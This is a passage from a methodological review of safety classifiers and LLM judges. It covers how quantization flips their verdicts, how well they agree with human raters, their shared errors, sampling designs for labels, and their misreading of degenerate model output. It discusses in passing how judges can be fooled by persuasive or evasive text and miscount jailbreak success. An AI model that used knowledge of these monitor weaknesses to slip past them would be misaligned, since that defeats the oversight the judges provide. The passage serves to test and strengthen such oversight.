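| Cigarettes | 97.0% | 87.8% | −9.2 |
| Gunmen | 72.6% | 68.7% | −3.9 |
| Violence | 88.6% | 83.1% | −5.5 |

Xu and colleagues call the degradation slight, which is fair for the first three rows, but the losses on cigarettes and violence are much larger. The violence set has about 11,000 images, so that loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on weapons is only one image out of 89. These are separate datasets, so the losses may have as much to do with where the images came from as with what they show. Compression reduced the time per image only from 0.313 to 0.305 seconds.

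*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* and *OpenGuardrails* may be the only published papers that report tests of quantized guard models for text, although model download pages could have others. Neither paper reports how many individual verdicts changed after quantization.

### Evidence from other judges

The best available evidence on changed verdicts comes from reward models, which do a different job from safety classifiers. Shewale and colleagues compressed reward models to 4 bits and compared their decisions on 2,985 pairs of answers. The table covers two of the four methods they tried, plain rounding and NF4. Plain rounding uses evenly spaced values, much as in the arithmetic above, while NF4 puts more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie.

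| Reward model | Decisions changed, NF4 | Accuracy change, NF4 | Decisions changed, plain rounding | Accuracy change, plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.8% | −2.08 points | 12.3% | −4.96 points |
| 1B | 4.0% | −0.03 | 7.0% | −1.54 |
| 1.7B | 3.6% | −0.97 | 6.2% | −3.32 |
| 3B | 2.4% | −0.90 | 3.0% | −0.34 |
| 4B | 1.2% | −0.44 | 2.3% | −0.60 |
| 8B | 1.2% | −0.20 | 1.6% | −0.74 |

NF4 changed 4% of the 1B model's decisions but barely affected its accuracy, because 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right.

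Smaller models changed more decisions because more of their decisions were close. On a larger set of comparisons under NF4, 24.9% of the 0.6B model's decisions had a gap below 2σ, compared with 7.0% of the 8B model's. Compressing the smallest version of a judge to 4 bits is therefore riskier than compressing a large one.

GPTQ did not reliably do better than plain rounding. On the 1B model, it changed 9.2% of decisions and lowered accuracy by 4.22 points, even though it reproduced the original model's calculations about three times more accurately than plain rounding did. GPTQ is designed to keep each layer's output close to the original, and it does not account for which decisions are near a tie. The good result in *OpenGuardrails* is therefore weak evidence of how GPTQ would affect another judge.

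Compression made some reward models easier to fool with persuasive wrong answers. On maths problems with one correct answer and three wrong ones written to mislead, the wrong answers fooled the 0.6B reward model 5.9% of the time before compression and 10.5% after plain rounding. But NF4 made a second family of reward models harder to fool. Compression might also make a guard model easier or harder to fool with text written to evade a safety filter, so the test should include such text.

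In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found that new errors and corrected ones also nearly cancel out in decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list. They compared a 27B model with a 4-bit version of it on 31,275 questions. The 4-bit version got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. Another 134 changed from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, while 3.2% of the decisions changed.

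Their results also show that a single flip rate can hide a much higher rate on some requests. In one test, the 9B model had to match requests to a list of purposes, and some requests fitted none of them. The 4-bit versions changed 2.0% to 2.6% of decisions on those requests and only 0.2% on the rest. Harmful items in ordinary traffic are also a minority that the judge has to pick out, so their flip rate could be much higher than the overall rate.

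More answers change as the bit width falls. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a 7B general-purpose model changed 1.5% of its answers at 8 bits, between 3.4% and 4.8% at 4 bits, and 10.8% at 2 bits. Its accuracy at 4 bits stayed within 0.3 points of the original. Most of this evidence is consistent with a guard model changing roughly 1% to 2% of its verdicts at 8 bits and 1% to 12% at 4 bits.

### Faults that look like compression damage

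A compressed judge often runs in different software from the original, and setup errors can change its verdicts, as compression can. Mistakes in the conversation template are common. With the wrong template, Llama Guard may assess the request instead of the answer and give plausible verdicts on the wrong text. An extra line break before the verdict can make the software read the scores from the wrong token. Using the wrong tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives the judge entirely different input.

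To rule these out, a team can print the tokens each version receives and check that they match. It can also run the 16-bit original in the new software. If many of the original's verdicts change, compression isn't the cause.

The effect of batching is harder to notice. Serving software processes several texts at once and often adds filler tokens, called padding, to make them the same length. This slightly changes the order and rounding of the arithmetic, which rarely matters at 16 bits. Abbas and colleagues tested whether it matters at 8 bits by giving six models the same 500 multiple-choice items in four batch arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit choices and at most 0.6% of the 16-bit ones. In two of the models, it changed more choices than going from 16 to 8 bits did. Padding alone changed 2.2% to 5.6% of 8-bit choices in the three models tested for it.

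The cause was the rounding of activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. A tiny difference can cause an activation to be rounded to a neighbouring 8-bit value, and the difference then grows. When the researchers kept activations at 16 bits, the effect fell to the level of the original models. NF4 was also stable because it compresses only the weights.

These were general-purpose models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, not guard models judging text. But Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 also rounds activations to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token. In one variant that Abbas and colleagues tested, each token's activations were rounded separately, and the outputs of five of six models still depended on the batch. A team that uses the 4-bit Llama Guard should check whether the model's verdicts change with the batch.

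Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several such effects, as well as the effect of compression, on the same 2,400 decisions. An engine is the software that runs the model, and a kernel is a low-level routine that does part of the model's arithmetic.

| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B | Decisions changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
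| Batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel, 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Compression to 4 bits clearly has the largest effect. The smallest effects of 8-bit compression are about as large as the largest effect of a restart, so a single comparison could easily mislead. The choice of kernel is easy to overlook because the library version used in the tests selected one based on which other packages were installed, without notifying the user. Restarts had the largest effect on a 4-bit version that also rounds activations. In another engine, which handled one text at a time, the 16-bit models gave identical results after every restart.

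### A test with paired verdicts

To test a compressed judge, a team should run it and the original on the same texts, drawn from the traffic or study the judge is meant for, with extra items from rare categories and languages. Both versions should use the same engine, template and batches, preferably with one text at a time. The team should also restart the compressed judge and rerun it, ideally more than once, to see how often it disagrees with itself. For every item, the team should save both token scores as well as the verdict.

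Suppose a team does this with 2,000 answers, and the original judge flags 400 of them.

| | Compressed: harmful | Compressed: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: harmful | 342 | 58 | 400 |
| Original: harmless | 60 | 1,540 | 1,600 |
| Total | 402 | 1,598 | 2,000 |

The flagged share rises only from 20.0% to 20.1%, but 118 verdicts change, a flip rate of 5.9%. The compressed judge drops 58 of the 400 original flags, or 14.5%, but adds flags to only 3.8% of the other answers. If all the original verdicts were correct, the compressed judge's recall would be 85.5%.

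McNemar's test checks whether verdicts flip more often in one direction than the other. It ignores the items on which the two versions agree and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way. For 60 flips against 58, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.93, so there is no evidence that flips favor one direction. This doesn't show that the two judges are equivalent, because the p-value can be just as high when the flip rate is much higher than 5.9%, as it would be with 600 flips each way.

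The team should repeat the count for each category and language. Suppose 200 of the answers are about self-harm, and the compressed judge drops 20 flags there and adds 4. That is a net loss of 16 flags, or 8 percentage points, even though the total for all categories rose by two. McNemar's test gives p = 0.0015. With a dozen categories, one p-value may well fall below 0.05 by chance, so a stricter limit makes sense. Dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a limit of about 0.004, and the self-harm result is still below it.

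A flip shows that the two versions disagree but not which one is right, so someone has to read the answer to find out. The team can measure the difference in accuracy by labeling only the 118 flips instead of all 2,000 answers, because when both versions give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong.

Measuring the flip rate requires no labels. Shewale and colleagues found that 200 to 500 items were enough to predict the rate on similar data to within about a percentage point. A sample that size is too small to estimate the rate for each category. If a category has 100 items and none of them flips, its true rate could still be around 3%.

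A team can use the original judge's scores to decide where to collect more data. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a small decision model whose score gaps before compression predicted its flip rate to within 1.3 points at every bit width tested. The researchers fitted a straight line relating the gaps before and after compression on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Without such a fit, a team can still run the original judge on a sample of its traffic and count the items that score close to the threshold. Compression will change more verdicts in a product with many borderline texts than on a benchmark full of obvious ones.

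### Resetting the threshold

Compression sometimes moves most scores in the same direction. Abbas and colleagues found this in general-purpose models answering yes-or-no questions. One model's share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19% at 4 bits, although the correct share was 62%. In a 1B model, quantization lowered the share from 48% to 38%. In both cases, they estimated a single correction on half of the questions and added it to all the model's scores on the other half. This removed the loss of calibration (how well scores match real frequencies) that the shift had caused.

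Changing a judge's threshold has the same effect as shifting every gap between its "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a constant. Suppose compression lowers every gap by 0.4. An item that had a probability of 0.5, exactly at the threshold, now has a probability of 0.40, so moving the threshold to 0.40 restores the original verdicts.

Real changes are less uniform, so the team needs data to find the new threshold. If the compressed judge in the example had dropped 100 flags and added 18, the flagged share would have fallen from 20.0% to 15.9%. The team could use half of the items to lower the threshold until the compressed judge flagged the same share as the original, then measure the flip rate again on the other half. Testing on the items used to pick the threshold would make the result look better than it is. If the items have human labels, it is better to match the false positive rate, because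 the original's flagged share may be wrong.

A new threshold can't undo flips that go in both directions. With 60 flips one way and 58 the other, almost any threshold change that restores some dropped flags also adds flags elsewhere. A new threshold also can't improve a weak judge's ability to tell yes from no. The model whose "yes" share fell to 19% was barely better than chance at this before compression, and the correction didn't change that.

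A single threshold may also not suit every language. The 4-bit Llama Guard flagged fewer harmless texts than the 1B model in English but more in six other languages, so raising its threshold to fix those six would also make it miss more harmful English text. A team with enough labelled data can set a threshold for each language. Otherwise, it may do better to keep the judge at 8 or 16 bits.

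## Checking a judge against human raters

The flip rate measures how often a compressed judge's verdicts differ from the original's, but the original may have been wrong. Measuring how often a judge is right requires people to label some of the same answers. The results of such studies vary widely. In several from 2026, judges agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, while in one of the largest studies the judges do little better than chance. Much of the difference comes from which answers people labelled and what they counted as harmful.

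### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a person and a judge label the same 100 answers.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: harmful | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater: harmless | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, but most answers are harmless, so they would often agree by luck. If each of them called a random 10% of the answers harmful, both would say "harmful" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond this chance level by the most that was possible:

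κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The value is low because the judge found only 4 of the 10 harmful answers. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the rater on 90 answers and have a kappa of 0. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial".

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real data. The study tested chatbots acting as mental health counsellors, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had two experts label 100 dialogues. The judge's agreement with the experts ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Here, most dialogues were harmful. The published rates imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, and that the judge flagged 75 of those 82 and 5 of the 9 the expert called harmless.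 It also flagged 14 of the 23 that the second expert called harmless. The paper describes the alignment as strong, which is fair for finding harm but not for recognising harmless counselling.

A drawback of kappa is that it varies with the share of answers that are harmful, even when the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. A judge with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the answers are harmful, 0.74 when 10% are and 0.40 when 2% are. *Intent Laundering* (2026) gives percentage agreement instead of kappa because one class dominated its sample, but percentage agreement can hide poor recall when harm is rare. It is better to publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which readers can calculate kappa, percentage agreement, recall and the false positive rate.

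### Studies that report high agreement

The early checks were fairly small. According to *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), Mazeika and colleagues validated the HarmBench classifier, a 13B judge, on 600 human-labelled samples in 2024. JailbreakBench, another 2024 benchmark, includes 300 answers for comparing judges, each labelled by majority vote of three people.

Eiras and colleagues took 100 of the JailbreakBench answers, half of them harmful, and ran four judges on them. They then had a language model rewrite each answer, keeping its meaning, as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so a reliable judge should have given nearly the same verdicts as before. The table gives each judge's miss rate, followed by its false positive rate.

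| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

The story style raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 24 points. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, but its misses rose from one to six while its false positives fell from six to three. Each rate is based on 50 answers, so a single answer changes it by two points. Eiras and colleagues point out that the three newer judges may have been trained on these answers or very similar ones, in which case their scores are too high.

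Some of the 2026 studies compare judge-human agreement with agreement between humans. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 answers, with two people labelling each one. The judge agreed with individual raters in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76). With only 90 answers, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had three people and two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, score 80 texts on 20 safety principles. On final answers, the average kappa was 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people. On the models' written reasoning, the averages were 0.71 and 0.62, respectively. Each rater gave 1,600 scores, but they come from only 80 texts, so they carry less information than 1,600 separate labels would.

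The judge in *Intent Laundering* was about as good as a single human expert. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 90% of 100 answers, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 82%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's label. With three raters and two possible labels, 82% pairwise agreement means that each expert matched the majority about 91% of the time on average, partly because their own votes helped to form it.

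In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B matched the consensus of two raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, with a kappa of 0.90. All five of its errors were false positives. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched the majority of three raters on 93.8% of 225 answers when judging whether they were unsafe. On questions about whether the answer showed an understanding of the danger, agreement ranged from 80.0% to 96.4%.

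Two studies cover Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and native speakers, who used the same policy and scoring guide as the judge. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports only 0.65 to 0.69 for GPT-4o in the same languages. Its raters could also answer "ambiguous", a third option that gives people and judges another way to disagree. Its kappa was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and lowest for tricky or ambiguous requests (0.56).

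### Misses and harmless requests

A judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still miss many of the harmful ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated evaluators with researchers' labels on 600 answers from four models, including many answers that the evaluators had not flagged. The evaluators matched the researchers' labels on 89.0% of the answers. They wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, or about 8 false positives and 58 misses.

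The researchers also took every answer on which the evaluators disagreed with the human label and relabelled it blind. This can correct human mistakes, but it can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the answers that the person and the evaluators both got wrong in the same way. Including a random sample of the agreed answers in the relabelling would show how common these shared mistakes are.

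*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also found more misses than false positives. One annotator labelled 618 answers, including 538 doubtful cases where an automated grader had abstained or given different verdicts over five runs. The annotator agreed with the automated labels on 66% of the sample. Against the annotator's labels, the automated ones included 152 misses and 60 false positives. On the other 80 answers, the grader had given the same verdict all five times, yet the annotator agreed with only 63 of those verdicts. Some of the 17 disagreements could be the annotator's mistakes, but there is no way to tell how many with only one annotator.

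In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects. Two people labelled each of 2,869 answers, with a kappa of 0.751, and a third settled disagreements. The automated verdict was the majority vote of the HarmBench classifier, StrongREJECT and BeaverDam-7B.

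On harmful requests, the vote had a false positive rate of 10.0% and a miss rate of 18.3%. On harmless requests, these rose to 23.4% and 42.2%. People found 45 harmful answers among the 1,435 replies to harmless requests, while the judges flagged 352. With a 42.2% miss rate, only about 26 of those 352 flags were right. The miss rate on harmless requests is less certain than the false positive rate because it depends on only 45 answers. Tan and colleagues traced some of the false positives to sensitive words in harmless text.

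### A Coin Flip for Safety

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges decide whether an attack on a model has succeeded, a common task in safety research. They put 100 HarmBench requests to Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, both directly and with four published attacks. The judges were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

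People scored each answer from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance. A 3 meant the answer gave some relevant information with significant caveats, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The raters judged only whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves. Workers on the labelling platform Labelbox, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful.

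The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones. These add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, so the 6,442 in the introduction must be a slip. The paper also swaps the percentages, listing the harmful answers as 78% of the set and the harmless ones as 22%. Its remark that high scores were rarer than low ones fits the counts.

For the main test, the researchers drew 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% on Gemma 3 27B's. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, which matters when evaluating small or compressed models.

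A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B above a harmless one in only 48% to 64% of pairs, depending on the attack, and random scoring would give 50%. Average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 easiest requests, but the researchers had picked those requests by the judges' accuracy on them. When they adjusted the attacks' success rates for false positives, some fell sharply.

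The main limitation is that people labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Most attacks fail, and the researchers did not want to spend their labelling budget on obvious refusals. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, and other judges are more likely to wrongly flag these answers than other harmless ones.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Two judges label the same 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

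| Human label | First judge | Answers | Second judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Flags | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless | Flags | 45 | 36 |
| Harmful | Passes | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless | Passes | 855 | 9 |

Over all 1,000 answers, the second judge has a recall of 86% and a specificity of 95%. Among the 135 that the first judge flagged, its recall is 90% but its specificity is only 20%. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from that group, its accuracy would be 55%. So a decent judge can score close to chance on answers chosen this way, and the figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* describe a hard subset of the answers that judges classify.

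They also give little information about misses, because no person read the answers that StrongREJECT passed as harmless. The researchers expected it to miss few harmful answers, but the miss rate in *AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that misses may not be rare.

The result still matters for research on attacks, because an attack success rate counts the flagged answers. A researcher who doubts those flags can't resolve the doubt by running another guard model on the same answers.

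### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies, none of which was designed to test the effect of compressing either the judge or the model being judged.

| Study | Judge | Judge size | Items | Human raters | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 97 | Consensus of 2 | 94.8% | 0 misses, 5 false positives |
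| *Safety for Whom?* | GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 225 | Majority of 3 | 93.8% | – |
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 7B | 100 | Majority of 3 | 93% | 1 miss, 6 false positives |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 100 | Majority of 3 | 92% | 2 misses, 6 false positives |
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 13B | 100 | Majority of 3 | 83% | 6 misses, 11 false positives |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 9B | 100 | Majority of 3 | 70% | 25 misses, 5 false positives |
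| *Intent Laundering* | Language model | – | 100 | Majority of 3 | 90% | – |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Three evaluators | – | 600 | Disagreements relabelled | 89.0% | About 58 misses, 8 false positives |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Language model | – | 90 | 2 per item | 86.7% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 91 | First expert | 86.8% | 7 misses, 5 false positives |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 90 | Second expert | 80.0% | 4 misses, 14 false positives |
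| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 80 | 3 per item | Kappa 0.71 to 0.74 | – |
| Tan and colleagues, harmless requests | Vote of three judges | Up to 13B | 1,435 | 2, then a third | 76% | 19 misses, about 326 false positives |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Automated graders | – | 618 | 1 | 66% | 152 misses, 60 false positives |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Four judges | Up to 13B | 2,746 | Researchers and hired labellers | 53% or 57% | – |

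Model size explains little of this. On the same 100 answers, WildGuard at 7B scores ten points higher than the 13B HarmBench classifier. The table includes no single judge known to be smaller than 7B, so it is not evidence that a 1B or 4-bit judge would be reliable.

The choice of items probably matters most. Llama Guard 3 scores above 90% in two of the studies, yet it was one of the four judges whose average was close to chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Studies that include extra borderline answers also report lower figures. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had a person label 250 answers, with extra ones from just above and below the judge's threshold, and found 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, agreement was only 56% on the answers where the grader's verdicts had been split.

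A judge's reliability also depends on which model it is judging. The HarmBench classifier's 13-point gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B arose even though both models answered the same requests. Writing style may be one cause, since it differs between models and the experiment by Eiras and colleagues showed that style alone can change a verdict. A judge that has passed a check on one model's answers therefore needs to be checked again before it judges another model's.

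The meaning of a percentage score depends on class balance. A judge that flags nothing scores 50% on the balanced set in *A Coin Flip for Safety* but 90% in the kappa example. The mix of requests has a separate effect, as the results on harmless requests show. A benchmark of only harmful requests doesn't test how a judge treats an innocent question about drugs or weapons.

The raters and the judge may be applying different definitions of harm. Schwinn and colleagues' raters counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful, but the HarmBench classifier's instructions exclude vague or minimal instances. Lee and colleagues counted a dialogue as harmful from the second of five severity levels, "minimal concern", which people can easily disagree about. In *IndicSafeEval*, by contrast, the raters and the judge worked from the same guide, which helps explain the high kappa.

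### When judges agree with each other

Trusting several judges whenever they agree can reduce the need for expensive human labels, but it is unreliable when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges were each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 0.1%, and their majority vote would be wrong on 2.8%. But if all three misjudge the same 8% of answers, the vote is wrong on at least 8%.

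Schwinn and colleagues found that judges share errors. They took the answers that three of their four judges got wrong and checked the fourth judge's accuracy on them. If errors were independent, that accuracy would have stayed about the same. Instead it fell from 54% to 17% for one judge, from 59% to 30% for another and from 51% to 23% for a third. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels.

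The study's design may exaggerate this. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, so the set contains unusually many answers that look harmful. And wherever the raters defined harm differently from how the judges had learned it, all the judges would appear to be wrong together. Still, a vote does not protect against either problem. BeaverDam-7B, one of Tan and colleagues' three judges, had a false positive rate of 8.9% on harmless requests when used by itself, compared with 23.4% for the vote, although it missed more harmful answers.

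Disagreement between judges is more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong under any single definition of harm. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relabel the counsellors' replies, and it agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the model being judged. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but the other pairs of judges had only 0.47 and 0.48. The broad trends were still similar with each judge.

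*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement also depends on the subject. Six general-purpose models judged answers written by GPT-4o mini. The study used no human labels and measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

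| English answers | Same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and similar: is the answer safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions: is the answer safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions: is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 |

The judges agreed on the safety of advice in fields such as finance no more often than chance would predict. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, so part of the disagreement was about policy. The 99.8% in the last row is high mainly because very few answers were refusals.

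Asking one judge the same question repeatedly doesn't show that it is right either. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine leading models by repeating requests, adding meaningless random text to the instructions, or swapping the order of two arguments. On average, these variations changed 2% to 9% of a model's verdicts on items chosen to be uncertain. These tests measure stability, but the annotator rejected 17 of 80 unanimous verdicts, so a stable verdict can still be wrong.

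### How to label a sample

A team that wants to rely on a judge should start with a codebook, a short guide that defines harm and says how to label difficult cases. These include partial help with warnings, instructions that wouldn't work, harmful details inside a story, a refusal followed by the procedure, and incoherent text. It also helps to separate refusal from harm. Tan and colleagues' raters chose between a refusal, a harmless response and a harmful one. If the judge accepts a written policy, it should get the same definitions. The raters can try the codebook on about 30 answers, discuss where they differed and revise it, but those answers shouldn't count towards the results.

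The sample should include answers from every judged model and every condition, such as each bit width in a study of compressed models. It also needs both flagged and unflagged answers, and the team has to record what share of each group it labelled. Suppose a judge flagged 500 of 5,000 answers, and the team labels 150 from each group. The raters find 120 harmful answers among the flagged ones and 3 among the unflagged. Within the sample, the judge caught 120 of 123 harmful answers, a recall of 98%. Scaled up to the full set, that is about 400 harmful answers among the 500 flagged and 90 among the 4,500 unflagged, so the judge's recall is about 400 out of 490, or 82%.

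Even that figure is uncertain because it depends on three answers. The 95% interval for the share of harmful answers in the unflagged group runs from about 0.7% to 5.7%, which would put recall between 61% and 93%. In a case like this, most extra labels should go to the unflagged group.

Two people should label every answer independently. They should see the request and the answer but not the judge's verdict, the name of the judged model or the condition. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* kept the verdicts in a separate file. The answers should be in random order, so that raters don't see all of one model's output together. A third person should settle disagreements, but the team should keep the original labels and report the kappa between the two raters. If kappa is low, as it was for Abbas and colleagues' annotators, the codebook probably needs work before the team treats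 disagreements with the judge as the judge's errors.

The number of labels depends on what the team wants to measure. The table gives approximate 95% margins for a simple random sample.

| Result | 100 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 90% | ±5.9 points | ±3.4 | ±1.9 |
| Recall of 80%, half of the answers harmful | ±11 points | ±6.4 | ±3.5 |
| Recall of 80%, a tenth of the answers harmful | ±25 points | ±14 | ±7.8 |
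| Kappa of 0.76, half of the answers harmful | ±0.13 | ±0.07 | ±0.04 |
| Kappa of 0.33, a tenth of the answers harmful | ±0.35 | ±0.20 | ±0.11 |

One hundred labels are enough to show that a judge is very bad, but not to measure its recall when harm is rare, because only about ten of the answers would be harmful. The true value behind the kappa of 0.33 in the example at the start of this section could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.68. Three hundred labels give a usable figure for overall agreement, and for recall if about half of the labeled answers are harmful.

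These margins apply to the whole sample and widen when a team divides it. A study of eight models at three bit widths has 24 conditions, so 1,000 labels leave about 42 for each. With 42 labels, 90% agreement has a margin of about 9 points. If the team can't collect more labels, it can label fewer conditions thoroughly, starting with the ones it most wants to compare. It should store the labels and the sampling shares with the study's data, since the methods for correcting the results require both.

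## Judging broken or incoherent output from weak models

Some answers are hard to label as harmful or harmless because they make no sense. Very small models write such answers, and larger models can too if compression or further training has damaged them. Guard models often flag this text as harmful, so a study may report that a model has become dangerous when it has mostly stopped working.

### Kinds of broken output

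Six kinds of output are especially likely to mislead a judge. Researchers have measured some of the errors in the table, but the others are only plausible.

| Output | What it looks like | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | One word or phrase over and over | A guard model calls it harmful | Measured |
| Word salad | The right vocabulary for the request, but no meaning | A guard model calls it harmful | Plausible |
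| Echo | The request again, perhaps reworded | A judge calls it harmful | Observed, but without a rate |
| Cut-off text | An answer that stops at a token limit | A judge misses a refusal or harmful details that would have come later | Measured for refusals in two models, plausible for harm |
| Late refusal | A long preamble or an initial agreement, then a refusal | A keyword list counts it as compliance | Measured |
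| Willing but useless answer | "Sure, here is how", then nothing anyone could use | A judge calls it harmful | Measured |

The best measurements are of repetitive output. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to resist attacks that split a request into unusual tokens. Some of the fine-tuned models occasionally produced text such as a single repeated token. They classed an answer as degenerate if it had fewer than three words, if fewer than 20% of its words were distinct, or if it was long and could be compressed to less than a fifth of its length. Llama Guard 3 8B judged 73% of the degenerate answers unsafe, although they contained no harmful content, compared with 16% of the other answers.

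This can produce a large error in a single result. In one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, 24% of the answers to 200 plain harmful requests were degenerate. Llama Guard judged 38 of the 200 answers unsafe, but all but one of those were degenerate. For a version of Gemma 3 4B under attack, not counting degenerate answers lowered the attack success rate from 64% to 24.5%. Most of the study's other results barely changed, because few of the answers were degenerate. Fine-tuning, not compression, had damaged these models, so the 73% may not carry over to the output of compressed models.

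General-purpose judges can also label degenerate text as unsafe. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, changed the internal activations of Llama 2 7B to suppress its refusals. At the strongest setting, GPT-4.1 judged 97 of 100 answers unsafe and, in a separate check, found 19 of the 100 degenerate. Because it judged only three answers safe, it must have judged at least 16 of the degenerate ones unsafe. Some of those verdicts may be right, because text with repeated phrases can still contain readable instructions.

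Word salad probably has a similar effect, though the evidence comes from tests on coherent text and blank answers. Tan and colleagues traced some false positives to sensitive words in harmless text, and a garbled answer about weapons contains many such words. The request may also sway the judge, as it did when a blank replaced every answer.

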